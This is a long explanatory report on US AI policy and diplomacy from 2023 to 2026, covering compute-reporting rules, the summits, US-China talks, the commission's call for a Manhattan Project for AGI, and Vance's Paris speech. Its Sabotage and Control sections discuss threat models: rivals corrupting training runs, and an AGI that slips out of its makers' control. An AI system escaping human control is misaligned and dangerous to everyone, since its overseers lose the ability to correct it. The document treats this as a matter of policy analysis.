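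*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on checking computing power, because a rival might need only a small cluster that inspectors do not watch. Another user replied that Anthropic's largest models had probably used more than 10^26 operations, and that the effect on such agreements depends on how much computing power the more dangerous capabilities need. Both points seem right, and a government would have to lower any threshold regularly to keep covering equally dangerous models.

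Biden's order allowed for this by telling the Commerce Department to update the technical conditions regularly. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report every quarter. The proposal kept the 10^26 figure, and the department had not finished the rule when Biden's term ended.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report when a foreign customer used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. For this he relied on emergency economic powers instead of the Defense Production Act. The department proposed a rule in January 2024 but did not finalize that one either. The rule would have given American officials some information about the models Chinese laboratories trained on machines rented from American companies, but none about the models they trained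 on their own machines.

### The order's instructions on international work

The opening principles of Biden's executive order on AI included promoting safety with other nations, "including our competitors". This was unusual for an American order on AI, and it showed that he was open to talks with China.

Section 11, which gave agencies their tasks abroad, was more cautious. Biden told the Secretary of State to lead efforts toward "a strong international framework for managing the risks and harnessing the benefits of AI", outside military and intelligence matters. The State Department would encourage allies and partners to support voluntary commitments like those the American companies had made in July, and would help to develop common regulatory principles for foreign nations. The Commerce Department would coordinate with allies on technical standards for matters such as terminology, data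 handling and risk management, and the Department of Homeland Security would coordinate with them on protecting critical infrastructure from AI. The section also set deadlines for a handbook on AI for developing countries and a global research agenda.

None of these tasks involved limiting the size of the models anyone could train or working out how one government could check on another's laboratories, so an agency could have completed them all without raising either subject with China. Biden chose to export the American model of voluntary promises, testing and standards.

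### Bletchley and the United Nations

Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. All of them, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that some of this harm might come from problems controlling the models.

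This was new evidence on a question that the Senate witnesses had mostly guessed at. The Chinese government had now endorsed the claim that frontier AI could go catastrophically wrong by accident. Accepting that risk is a precondition for wanting a joint pause, but it falls far short of agreeing to one.

The declaration was not binding. The governments' agenda for frontier AI was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "respective risk-based policies across our countries", and they acknowledged that national approaches might differ. They encouraged developers to be open about how they measured dangerous capabilities, but they set no limit on training and did not require models to pass any test. Their only firm plan was to meet again in 2024.

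Companies made the most specific promise at the next meeting, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers, including the leading American companies and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risk below them. This promise to stop under certain conditions came closer to a pause than anything the White House had obtained in July 2023. But each company chose its own thresholds and judged whether it had crossed them. Unlike a conditional pause, the promise did not depend on what rivals did.

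Meanwhile, the Biden administration took its ideas to the United Nations. On 21 March 2024 the General Assembly adopted, without a vote, its first resolution on AI, which the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, had introduced. She spoke of existential challenges and said that countries must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*. DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024) reported that China was among 123 co-sponsors.

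The resolution dealt mostly with using safe AI for economic development. Governments promised to help poorer countries get access to the technology, to respect human rights, and to encourage domestic rules that would find a system's weaknesses before anyone used it. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a note for the American Society of International Law, points out that the resolution created no rules, started no process for drafting a binding agreement and proposed no form of international governance. It also excluded military AI. In July the United States in turn supported a Chinese-sponsored resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries.

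The resolution drew such broad support partly because it called for so little. One with a limit on AI training would have had far fewer than 123 co-sponsors, and the United States would probably not have been among them.

### Direct talks with China

Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, and the talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists American delegates from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. It lists Chinese delegates from the foreign, science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the officials who would have to accept limits on military AI apparently did not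 attend.

The two governments gave rather different accounts of the talks. According to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the Americans called them "candid and constructive" and raised the misuse of AI, including by China, while the Chinese side objected to American restrictions. The newsletter Geopolitechs summarized the Chinese foreign ministry's version as very limited consensus with no agreement. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported that the talks produced no decisions or joint statement, but stressed that nobody had expected any.

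The disagreement shows how difficult it would have been to negotiate a joint limit on training. Export controls on chips were the main American tool for slowing Chinese AI, and China wanted them lifted. Any proposal for a joint limit would have raised the question of whether the United States would keep its controls while China honoured the limit. Washington could have offered to ease the controls in return for inspections, but American officials do not appear to have done so publicly. The two governments did not hold a second round of talks before Biden left office.

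At their last meeting, in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed on one point, that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published this in its own account of the meeting, and they signed no joint text. It was a political statement with no means of verifying compliance.

In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This had been published American policy since 2022, but it was a new commitment for China, which American officials had been urging for months to make it. The statement covered only one use of AI and did not limit what models either country could train. Still, it was the first time the two leaders had agreed on anything AI should not do.

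Four days later, the United States hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. The members came from nine countries and the European Union. The American institute, which the Commerce Department had set up after the October 2023 order, served as chair. In August, it had signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

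The members agreed to share research and work toward common testing methods, and they had tried a joint test on a model from Meta. Members did not have to accept or act on each other's results, and China was not a member. The network could in time have given several governments a common understanding of what counts as a dangerous model. An agreement to pause would require such an understanding, and the Chinese government would have to share it.

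### Keeping the lead

The October 2023 order had also called for a national security memorandum, which binds agencies much as an executive order does. Biden signed it on 24 October 2024. In it, he argued that the United States had benefited from a head start, but that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend on a scale American developers could not match without government help.

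Biden instructed agencies to attract foreign AI talent, help companies build data centres and power supplies, and adopt AI faster for defence and intelligence. He also made tracking competitors' spying on the American AI industry a top intelligence priority.

The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute the industry's main contact for testing and told it to test at least two frontier models for security risks, if the developers volunteered. An accompanying framework barred agencies from certain uses of AI, including removing humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The State Department was to write a strategy on international AI norms, with guidance on how to engage competitors. These limits applied only to the government's use of AI and did not restrict how fast companies developed it.

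Biden's final measure on AI exports was far more forceful. On 13 January 2025, a week before he left office, the Commerce Department announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which divided the world into three groups:

- Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced AI chips almost freely.
- Most other countries faced caps on how many they could import, with larger allowances for data centres that met American security standards.
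- China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes remained shut out.

For the first time, the department also required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced models. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the 2023 order, unless the weights were already public.

This rule was the only measure of Biden's presidency that let officials deny a company permission for something because its model was above a compute threshold. This power covered only the export of model weights. A company could still train a model of any size in the United States and sell access to it over the internet without a licence. The rule therefore limited who could hold the strongest models, but not how strong American developers could make them.

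On 14 January Biden signed another order, to make federal land available for very large AI data centres. In his farewell address the next day he said that AI needed safeguards and that "America — not China — must lead the world in the development of AI". His officials do not seem to have thought these aims conflicted. In their view, a comfortable lead would give a country time to test its models carefully, which it would not have in a close race.

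That is the best argument for export controls as a safety policy, since a wider lead would let the United States pause briefly with less risk of falling behind. But a lead improves safety only if the leader eventually uses it to slow down, and Biden's measures never specified when a company should do so.

### Groundwork or substitute

Someone who favours a pause could see the Biden years as necessary preparation. To enforce a limit on training, a government has to know where the large clusters are, hear about big runs before they start, and employ people who can test the resulting models. The 2023 order began to supply the first two, and the AI Safety Institute supplied the third. Test results would also have helped with Altman's objection that nobody would know when to end a pause. A legislature can turn an existing reporting system into a licensing system by adding a power to refuse training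 runs.

The diplomacy can be read the same way. By November 2024 the Chinese government had acknowledged catastrophic risk at Bletchley, met American officials in Geneva and agreed on a rule for nuclear weapons. Cold War rivals also began with modest steps, and two governments that had never discussed AI could hardly start by inspecting each other's data centres.

The other reading is that these measures replaced a limit and made one less likely. None of them would have delayed a company's next training run. The voluntary commitments let companies and officials show that they were responding to the danger, which probably weakened the demand for something stricter. Congress never gave the president the power to block a training run, and Biden did not campaign publicly for it. The export rules probably made China more suspicious of any limit Washington might propose.

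These readings are partly compatible, because a register of clusters is useful for a later limit whether or not its creator wanted one. The evidence on intent, though, leans toward a substitute for a pause. Officials preparing for a joint limit would have had to work out how to verify it, and one would expect that task to appear in the instructions on international work or in the strategy for engaging competitors. Biden's 2023 order gave dozens of detailed assignments with deadlines, but did not include this one.

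The groundwork was also easy to undo, because most of it rested on executive action. Republicans had promised in their July 2024 platform to repeal the 2023 order, arguing that it hindered innovation. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. Developers no longer had to report their training runs. In May 2025 the new administration also announced that it would rescind the export framework, two days before companies had to start complying. The older controls on selling advanced chips to China remained, as did the testing institute, which was renamed that June but kept its voluntary agreements with the laboratories.

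## The 2024 commission report calling for a Manhattan Project for AI

On 19 November 2024, three days after Biden and Xi met in Lima, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body, recommended something close to the opposite of a pause. It asked Congress to fund a national programme to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive tasks, before China did.

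The commission grew out of Congress's debate around 2000 over China's entry to the World Trade Organization and permanent normal trade terms, Commissioner Michael Kuiken said in ChinaTalk's *The China Commission's Report*. Congress approved both, but wanted someone to keep watch on China and on the executive branch. Party leaders in Congress choose the members, many of whom have worked in government. Kuiken spent nearly 23 years in the Senate, and John Thune, the Senate Republican leader, chose Randall Schriver, a former assistant secretary of defense, for his current term, according to the USCC's *Commission Members*. A Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing.

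The commission can only make recommendations, so its influence depends on persuasion. When members chosen by both parties agree on an idea, legislators see that it is respectable on either side. But Congress asked the commission to study the security effects of trade with China, not to judge whether advanced AI is safe to build.

### What the commission recommended

In the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024), the commissioners put AGI first among 32 recommendations. They wanted Congress to create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program", modelled on the secret American effort to build the atomic bomb, that would race to AGI and acquire it. They named two specific actions, among others they left unstated:

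- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with the money to pay for them.
- Congress would direct the Secretary of Defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in defence procurement.

A supplier that receives a DX-rated order must fill it before any other, including ordinary military orders. This priority system rests largely on the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to make developers report their training runs. Under a DX rating, a company such as Nvidia would have had to serve the AGI programme ahead of its commercial customers. The government could not have used the rating to order more chips from Taiwan, where TSMC made almost all of the advanced ones.

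All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report as a whole, which does not show that each was equally keen on a race to AGI. They agreed separately that ten recommendations mattered most. They gave no budget or deadline for the AGI programme and did not say which agency should run it. Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that they had more or less left the contracts to the executive branch.

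The project's goal was unclear. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in every cognitive domain, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". In *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, written on the day of the report's release, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that a system that is only as good as people cannot also be better than the best of them. The second half of the definition describes superintelligence. A contractor could have claimed success under the first half years before anyone built a system that met the second.

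### The case for a state programme

The commissioners gave part of the argument in the report's technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (USCC, 2024), where they wrote that whichever country secures a lead in key technologies, particularly those that reward the first mover, "will tip the balance of power in its favor". AGI is perhaps the strongest candidate for such a technology. A country that had it could run thousands of copies of a first-rate researcher on weapons, codebreaking and chip design. It could also use them to improve its AI, so a lead of a few months might grow instead of shrinking.

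Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a fuller case five months earlier in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected the government to take over the most advanced AI work before the end of the decade, and thought it should. He argued that private laboratories cannot protect their models from a determined foreign intelligence service, so China may gain from any lead that American companies build. In his view, only a state can vet staff, guard sites and punish spies on the necessary scale. He also did not want a start-up's chief executive to command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal.

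He also argues that a lead would help with safety, because a country one or two years ahead could spend some of that time learning to control its systems. The Biden administration had a similar reason for wanting a lead.

The commissioners did not propose most of this. The two actions they proposed would have paid for computing power and sped up the programme, but would not have required better security at the laboratories, required safety tests or set a point at which the programme would slow down. Congress could have added all three when it wrote the law.

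### Was China racing?

Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised Palantir's chief executive, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence of this and found that the commissioners mentioned AGI only where they recommended building it.

Much of the technology chapter's evidence about AI in general points to an American lead. The commissioners judged that the United States led in most of the building blocks of AI, including models, advanced chips and total computing power. They cited an estimate that Chinese chipmakers were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors. They also described Chinese state investment funds that mostly fell short of their goals.

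Some of the chapter indirectly supports Helberg. The Chinese government built an atomic bomb by 1964 through a national crash programme called Project 596, and has run large state technology programmes since the 1980s. In 2017 it adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. A government with that record could start a race to AGI, and might not announce it.

Lovely thought the 2017 plan looked like ordinary industrial policy. Its 2030 target for the Chinese AI industry was 1 trillion yuan, which was not far above market analysts' existing projections and far too low for a country that expected to own a machine able to do all intellectual work. This is good evidence of what Chinese planners wanted in 2017, but weaker evidence of what they wanted in 2024, because ChatGPT had changed what governments everywhere thought possible.

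Later testimony supported Lovely's reading. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers do not aim for AGI and want to use AI as a powerful tool (Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). But Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that AGI is his company's goal, so a Chinese laboratory might reach AGI without a state programme. That would still worry Washington, but it would not be the rival Manhattan Project that Helberg's remark implied.

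Kuiken told Axios that Americans should assume they could be surprised at any time by how advanced China was, and should not wait for intelligence agencies to warn them. The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 had just surprised many people. There is also some historical support for his view. A few weeks before the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb by 1953.

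Fears about a rival's weapons programme have also proved exaggerated. Lovely recalled the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, though it turned out to have four. The original Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb, and the Americans continued it after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. A government that always assumes the worst avoids being surprised, but it will sometimes start racing when its rival is not, and the rival may then join in. Lovely observed that, of the United States and China, only the United States had a government commission publicly calling for a militarised race to AGI.

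### Sabotage

In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* argued against the plan. Its three writers, none of them hostile to American power, were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and former chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

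Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a declared bid for a monopoly on superintelligence to provoke sabotage by rivals. If the United States got superintelligence first and kept control of it, they argue, China would be at its mercy. If the United States lost control, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. Chinese leaders would want to prevent both outcomes, and they would have the means. They could spy on the project to track its progress, use cyberattacks to corrupt training runs and, as a last resort, attack data centres or the power plants that supply them, which are large, fixed and hard to hide. The United States could do the same to China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, on the model of nuclear deterrence.

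A defender of the commission's plan could reasonably reply that China would need to know how close the Americans were before it could time an attack, that satellite photographs do not show progress from better algorithms, and that bombing a data centre in Texas would risk war with a nuclear power. The defender could add that the threat applies to any American laboratory near superintelligence, whoever owns it, and that a guarded government site might be harder to sabotage than a company's. The point about ownership seems right in the narrow sense that sabotage is an objection to the race more than to state ownership of it. But a national programme adds a public statement of intent, which makes it hard for Chinese officials to believe that the data centres are only for chatbots.

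If deterrence of this kind worked, both countries would hold back from superintelligence without signing anything. That would resemble a conditional pause enforced by threats. Each side would be guessing at the other's progress, and a wrong guess could start a conflict. Inspections would reduce the guessing, so the verification that a negotiated pause needs would also be useful to governments that never agree to one.

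### Control

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, objects to the goal itself. In *The Hopium Wars*, an essay from October 2024, he argued that companies were closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so that the race was suicidal for both countries because the winner could not control what it had built. He wanted each government to impose binding safety standards on its own companies and to keep developing AI tools that people can control. Because each government would set the standards for its own protection, neither would have to trust the other to begin.

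Axios asked Kuiken about the worry over control. He said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week", but acknowledged that there were risks along the way that would need discussion. His answer is reasonable if the choice is between an American AGI and a Chinese one, each under its makers' control. It does not address Tegmark's objection, because an AGI that nobody can control is equally dangerous whichever country built it. When asked about regulation, Schriver said he worried more about complacency while China surged ahead.

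Aschenbrenner's reply is stronger. He thinks researchers can probably solve the problem of control, given time, and that the leading country is the one that will have time. On this view, a Manhattan Project makes caution possible. The disagreement is then about how long the problem will take to solve and whether the programme would lengthen or shorten the time available. A DX rating and many contracts would bring AGI closer. They would help with safety only if they extended the American lead by more than they brought AGI forward, and if officials then used the lead to slow down.

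### How far the comparison holds

| | Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | The commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| **Secrecy** | The army hid it from the public and nearly all of Congress | Public from the start, with no secrecy rules |
| **Cost** | About $2 billion by the end of 1945, or roughly $30 billion today | No figure |
| **Purpose** | A bomb, which a single test could prove | AGI, which has no agreed test |
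| **Ownership** | The government owned the main plants, the material and the weapons | Companies would work under contract, with ownership left open |

Federal money was a much less obvious contribution to AI in 2024 than it had been to the atomic bomb in 1942. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together put more than $200 billion into data centres and other capital projects in 2024, so a federal programme the size of the Manhattan Project would have been a modest addition to what companies were already spending.

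The Manhattan Project's secrecy worked poorly. The physicist Klaus Fuchs and other spies passed designs to Moscow, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. Secrecy would be harder for AI, since companies sell access to their models and researchers change employers. But the slow part of making a bomb was producing enriched uranium and plutonium, and advanced chips may be a similar bottleneck.

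Kuiken defended the comparison on the question of ownership, telling Axios that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme were both "contracts with industry". DuPont did build and run the plutonium works at Hanford, but it did not own the plutonium. If an AI company kept its model, a president who wanted to halt the work could cancel the contract, but the company could carry on with its investors' money. The president could stop work at once on a model the government owned. State ownership would therefore make an American pause easier to order, though admitting Chinese inspectors to a classified site would be hard.

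The Manhattan Project's aftermath is also relevant to the hope that the winner of a race can set the terms afterwards. In 1946, when only the United States had the bomb, it proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, the United States would give up its weapons once inspections were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons destroyed first, and the plan failed.

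### What followed

Congress did not create the programme. In February 2025 Kuiken and Schriver were still presenting the report to legislators and officials, and Axios noted that Congress was mostly occupied with its budget bill. The commission's second recommendation was that Congress end the duty-free treatment of imported parcels worth less than $800. Within a year, Trump had suspended the exemption and Congress had voted to repeal it. Many others had campaigned for that change, but the vote shows that legislators were willing to act on some of the commission's recommendations.

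The commission's next report, in November 2025, was also unanimous, according to *Opening Statement of Chair Reva Price* (2025). AGI no longer headed the list of recommendations. The main AI proposals in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) were to put tracking technology in export-controlled chips and to shift from selling the most advanced exportable chips to renting them out through the cloud, where American providers could watch for military use. One recommendation on advanced technology competition with China is classified, so the public cannot rule out that it mentions AGI.

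The commissioners later proposed a crash programme for quantum computers, which might break today's encryption, with a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. This time they acknowledged that, for the purposes of the recommendation, they presumed China was racing and was probably hiding its most advanced work.

By 2026 Schriver chaired the commission and Kuiken was vice chair, but its focus had moved to how China spreads and uses AI. In March, the USCC's *Two Loops* (2026) repeated the 2024 definition of AGI. It argued that China's open models need less computing power to run, so its factories can gather valuable industrial data even if American controls limit training. The annual report of 18 November 2026 contains 30 recommendations. According to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), those on AI include independent security reviews of Chinese open-weight models (models anyone can download)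 before they are used in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure. Exporters of advanced AI chips to China would also have to certify that the sales did not use up manufacturing capacity Americans needed. Radio Free Asia's summary mentions no AGI programme.

On 24 November 2025, Trump signed the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which calls for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order opens by describing a race for "global technology dominance" in AI, which was also the theme of Trump's AI Action Plan that July.

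Trump's instructions were about science. He told the Department of Energy, which grew out of the Manhattan Project and runs its laboratories, to combine federal supercomputers and scientific datasets into one platform. Researchers would use it to train specialised models, test hypotheses and automate experiments. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy (2025) said the aim was to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

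The order does not mention AGI, and it includes no DX rating or new money. The work depends on what Congress appropriates, and Scientific American noted that the order had no defined budget and came amid massive cuts to federal research grants. Companies could join through partnerships, with their own models and computing power, while pursuing AGI separately. Some of what the mission builds could still help them do that, since AI agents that automate research in chemistry may help to automate research on AI. In a departure from a race to be first, Trump also told officials to look for opportunities to work with scientists abroad.

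## Vice President Vance's speech at the Paris summit, February 2025

Within four days of returning to office in January 2025, Donald Trump signed two executive orders that changed American AI policy. Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy to other governments at a summit in Paris. His speech was the clearest sign yet of how the administration would respond to a request to limit AI development, though it had no legal force.

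### The January orders

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January in a list of 78 entries that also covered Arctic drilling and vaccination rules for federal workers. The reasons he gave in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) concerned diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, and none was specific to AI.

The revocation ended the Commerce Department's instructions to collect reports on large training runs and computing clusters. It left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could request the same information. Biden had used emergency powers to direct the department to make cloud companies report foreign customers. Those powers also remain available, since Trump told Congress in March that the national emergency over foreign cyberattacks was still in effect. The revocation did not cover Biden's national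 security memorandum on AI, but Trump told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's memoranda and recommend within 45 days which to rescind.

The second order, of 23 January, dealt only with AI. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave Trump's advisers 180 days to write an action plan for achieving this. Meanwhile, the advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind whatever obstructed the new policy. The White House budget office had 60 days to rewrite two memoranda on how agencies use and buy AI.

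Trump imposed no new requirements on companies, and the effect on a possible pause was indirect. A joint halt with China would at best preserve the American lead, so officials ordered to increase that lead had little reason to design one.

In his December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump described the revocation as ending his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze this industry". That description is hard to reconcile with the revoked order, which set no limit on training, though it may reflect a fear of what mandatory reporting would lead to.

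### The summit's new agenda

The Paris AI Action Summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, followed the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, but the French government had changed the focus before Vance arrived. According to *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, France made innovation and investment the main themes, alongside culture, the environment and access for poorer countries. It invited more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries, whereas Britain had limited Bletchley to about 100 people from 30 countries. President Emmanuel Macron used the event to announce €109 billion of investment in French AI.

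Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, complained that the organisers had "excised" discussion of risk. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, he described researchers presenting work on security threats in hotels around the city because the official programme had no place for it. The first International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio with work from more than a hundred experts, was given a back room. Anne Bouverot, who ran the summit for Macron, had recently called catastrophic risks "science fiction", according to Transformer's *Leaked*.

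At Seoul, governments had agreed to define the capabilities that would make a frontier model a severe risk, and they hoped to have proposals ready for Paris. Transformer also noted that the Paris statement contained no such thresholds and no plan for developing them. For anyone who wanted a pause, this was probably the summit's most important failure, because governments would need to agree on a danger threshold before they could pause together.

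### The speech

Vance spoke for about fifteen minutes on the second day. He never mentioned a pause and spoke mostly about ordinary regulation of products and companies. But several of his arguments also apply to a pause, and some apply more strongly to a pause than to ordinary regulation.

Vance began by saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety, the title of the first summit, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said that conferences on new technology tend to be too averse to risk and that AI called for the opposite attitude. Later he said that the AI future would be won by power stations and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". Near the end he added that this did not mean all safety concerns "go out the window, but focus matters", though he did not say which concerns he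 would keep. The priorities he set out were as much an argument against a testing rule as against a pause.

Vance made the familiar warning that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry", and he promised that the coming action plan would avoid an "overly precautionary" regime. A supporter of light rules could accept this argument, because it concerns only the degree of regulation. He also made a broader claim, that restricting the development of AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations". A pause restricts development by definition, so this was the closest he came to rejecting one outright.

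Vance described AI as a new industrial revolution, on a par with the steam engine. If that is right, a pause would delay large benefits to prevent accidents that engineers could fix as they went along. The people who asked for a pause expect something different. Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed out that Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought AI systems better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks would almost certainly arrive by 2030, and that Sam Altman had reportedly told Trump to expect AGI during his presidency. Vance did not argue that these forecasts were wrong.

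Vance returned to the subject in his closing story, about a sword that had belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. His hosts had let him hold it the day before. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". If countries treated AI as dangerous and chose "to hold ourselves back", he warned, the whole project that Lafayette and the American founders began would suffer. This is a good argument against a unilateral pause if AI is like a sword, but a sword doesn't tend to do things its owner does not intend, as the signatories of the 2023 letter feared AI would. The argument also has little force against a conditional pause, because people who might misuse AI would have to stop too.

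#### Europe and the incumbents

Vance's objections to European law had almost nothing to do with pausing AI. He criticised the EU's Digital Services Act for making platforms police "so-called misinformation", and its privacy law, the GDPR, for imposing compliance costs that small firms could not bear. He said the United States "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments imposing stricter rules on its technology companies. Neither law limits the training of AI models. He did not name the EU's AI Act, which comes closer to doing so. Under that law, the EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, but the law does not prohibit training larger models.

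He also said that those demanding safety rules most aggressively were very often companies that already had "an incumbent advantage in the market", and that governments should ask whether such rules would serve the public or the incumbent. Critics of the AI companies' own calls for a slowdown revived the argument in September 2026.

This is a serious objection to licensing, and Gary Marcus had raised it in the Senate in 2023. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that Vance might mean any safety regulation should be very light. *From the New World*, a newsletter hostile to AI regulation, went further in *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*. It connected the passage to people who wanted to "pause AI research" for fear of human extinction, and accused leading AI companies of helping to spread that fear.

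The argument works less well against a pause. If laboratories had stopped training anything more powerful than GPT-4 in 2023, OpenAI would have had the most to lose, because its competitors could have kept working up to that level. A permanent ceiling might be different, since it could keep newcomers from ever overtaking the leaders. Many of those asking for a pause, such as Bengio and Stuart Russell, were academics with no market position to protect.

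#### Authoritarian partners and workers

Vance did not name China, but most listeners probably understood the reference. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to protect American AI and chips from theft. He told the other governments that partnering with such regimes never pays off in the long term. His examples were subsidised security cameras and 5G equipment, which he said had let a foreign state into other countries' information systems. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released its R1 model only weeks before, and the model's low cost had made it attractive to many of the countries at the summit.

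Vance was advising countries on what to buy. Taken as a general principle, his advice would rule out a joint pause, which needs some kind of deal with China. But a pause with inspections would not depend on trust, whereas a country that buys a telecommunications network from a rival has to trust that rival for years.

Vance's promise about theft is also relevant to a pause, because Jason Matheny's best reason for one would disappear if the administration could secure American models without it. Brundage hoped for bipartisan agreement on protecting models but expected big challenges in carrying it out, for example in writing security requirements into federal contracts.

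Vance said AI would make people more productive and "will never replace human beings". He promised higher wages, schools that teach students to manage AI tools, and a say for American workers in major policy decisions. The pause letter had asked whether people should automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones. Vance in effect replied that this would not happen, but he offered no policy in case it did. His prediction may hold for the AI of 2025, but it would be very hard to sustain if the leading companies built what they were trying to build, an AI that matched people at every cognitive task.

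### The statement that the United States did not sign

The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* was not binding. The Prime Minister of Canada published the text and listed 58 states, including China, India and the Vatican, as supporters, along with the European Union and the African Union Commission. They agreed to widen access to AI, avoid concentrated markets, make the technology sustainable and strengthen international coordination. They also announced a platform for public-interest AI and a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. On safety, they praised the Bletchley and Seoul meetings, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and promised to keep addressing risks to the integrity of information.

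The summit declaration did not require signatories to limit anything, so the American refusal to sign it cannot be read as a refusal of limits on AI training. Reuters reported that the United States did not immediately explain its decision. An official from a signatory country told the Financial Times that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off, according to a report reposted by Unique Tokens as *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*. CSIS also cited the declaration's references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment as a reason.

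Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in The Times that the United States had wanted no mention of existential risk, the environmental effects of AI or the United Nations. The final text mentions the United Nations and the environment but not existential risk. If The Times was right, the United States got its way on the subject that matters most to supporters of a pause and refused to sign because of the other two. But the French organisers had their own reasons for leaving out existential risk, so the omission may not have required much American pressure.

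Britain gave nearly the opposite reason for not signing. A government spokesperson told the BBC (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*) that the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. The public explanation may have been incomplete, because a person close to the government told the Financial Times that the wording was "too restrictive".

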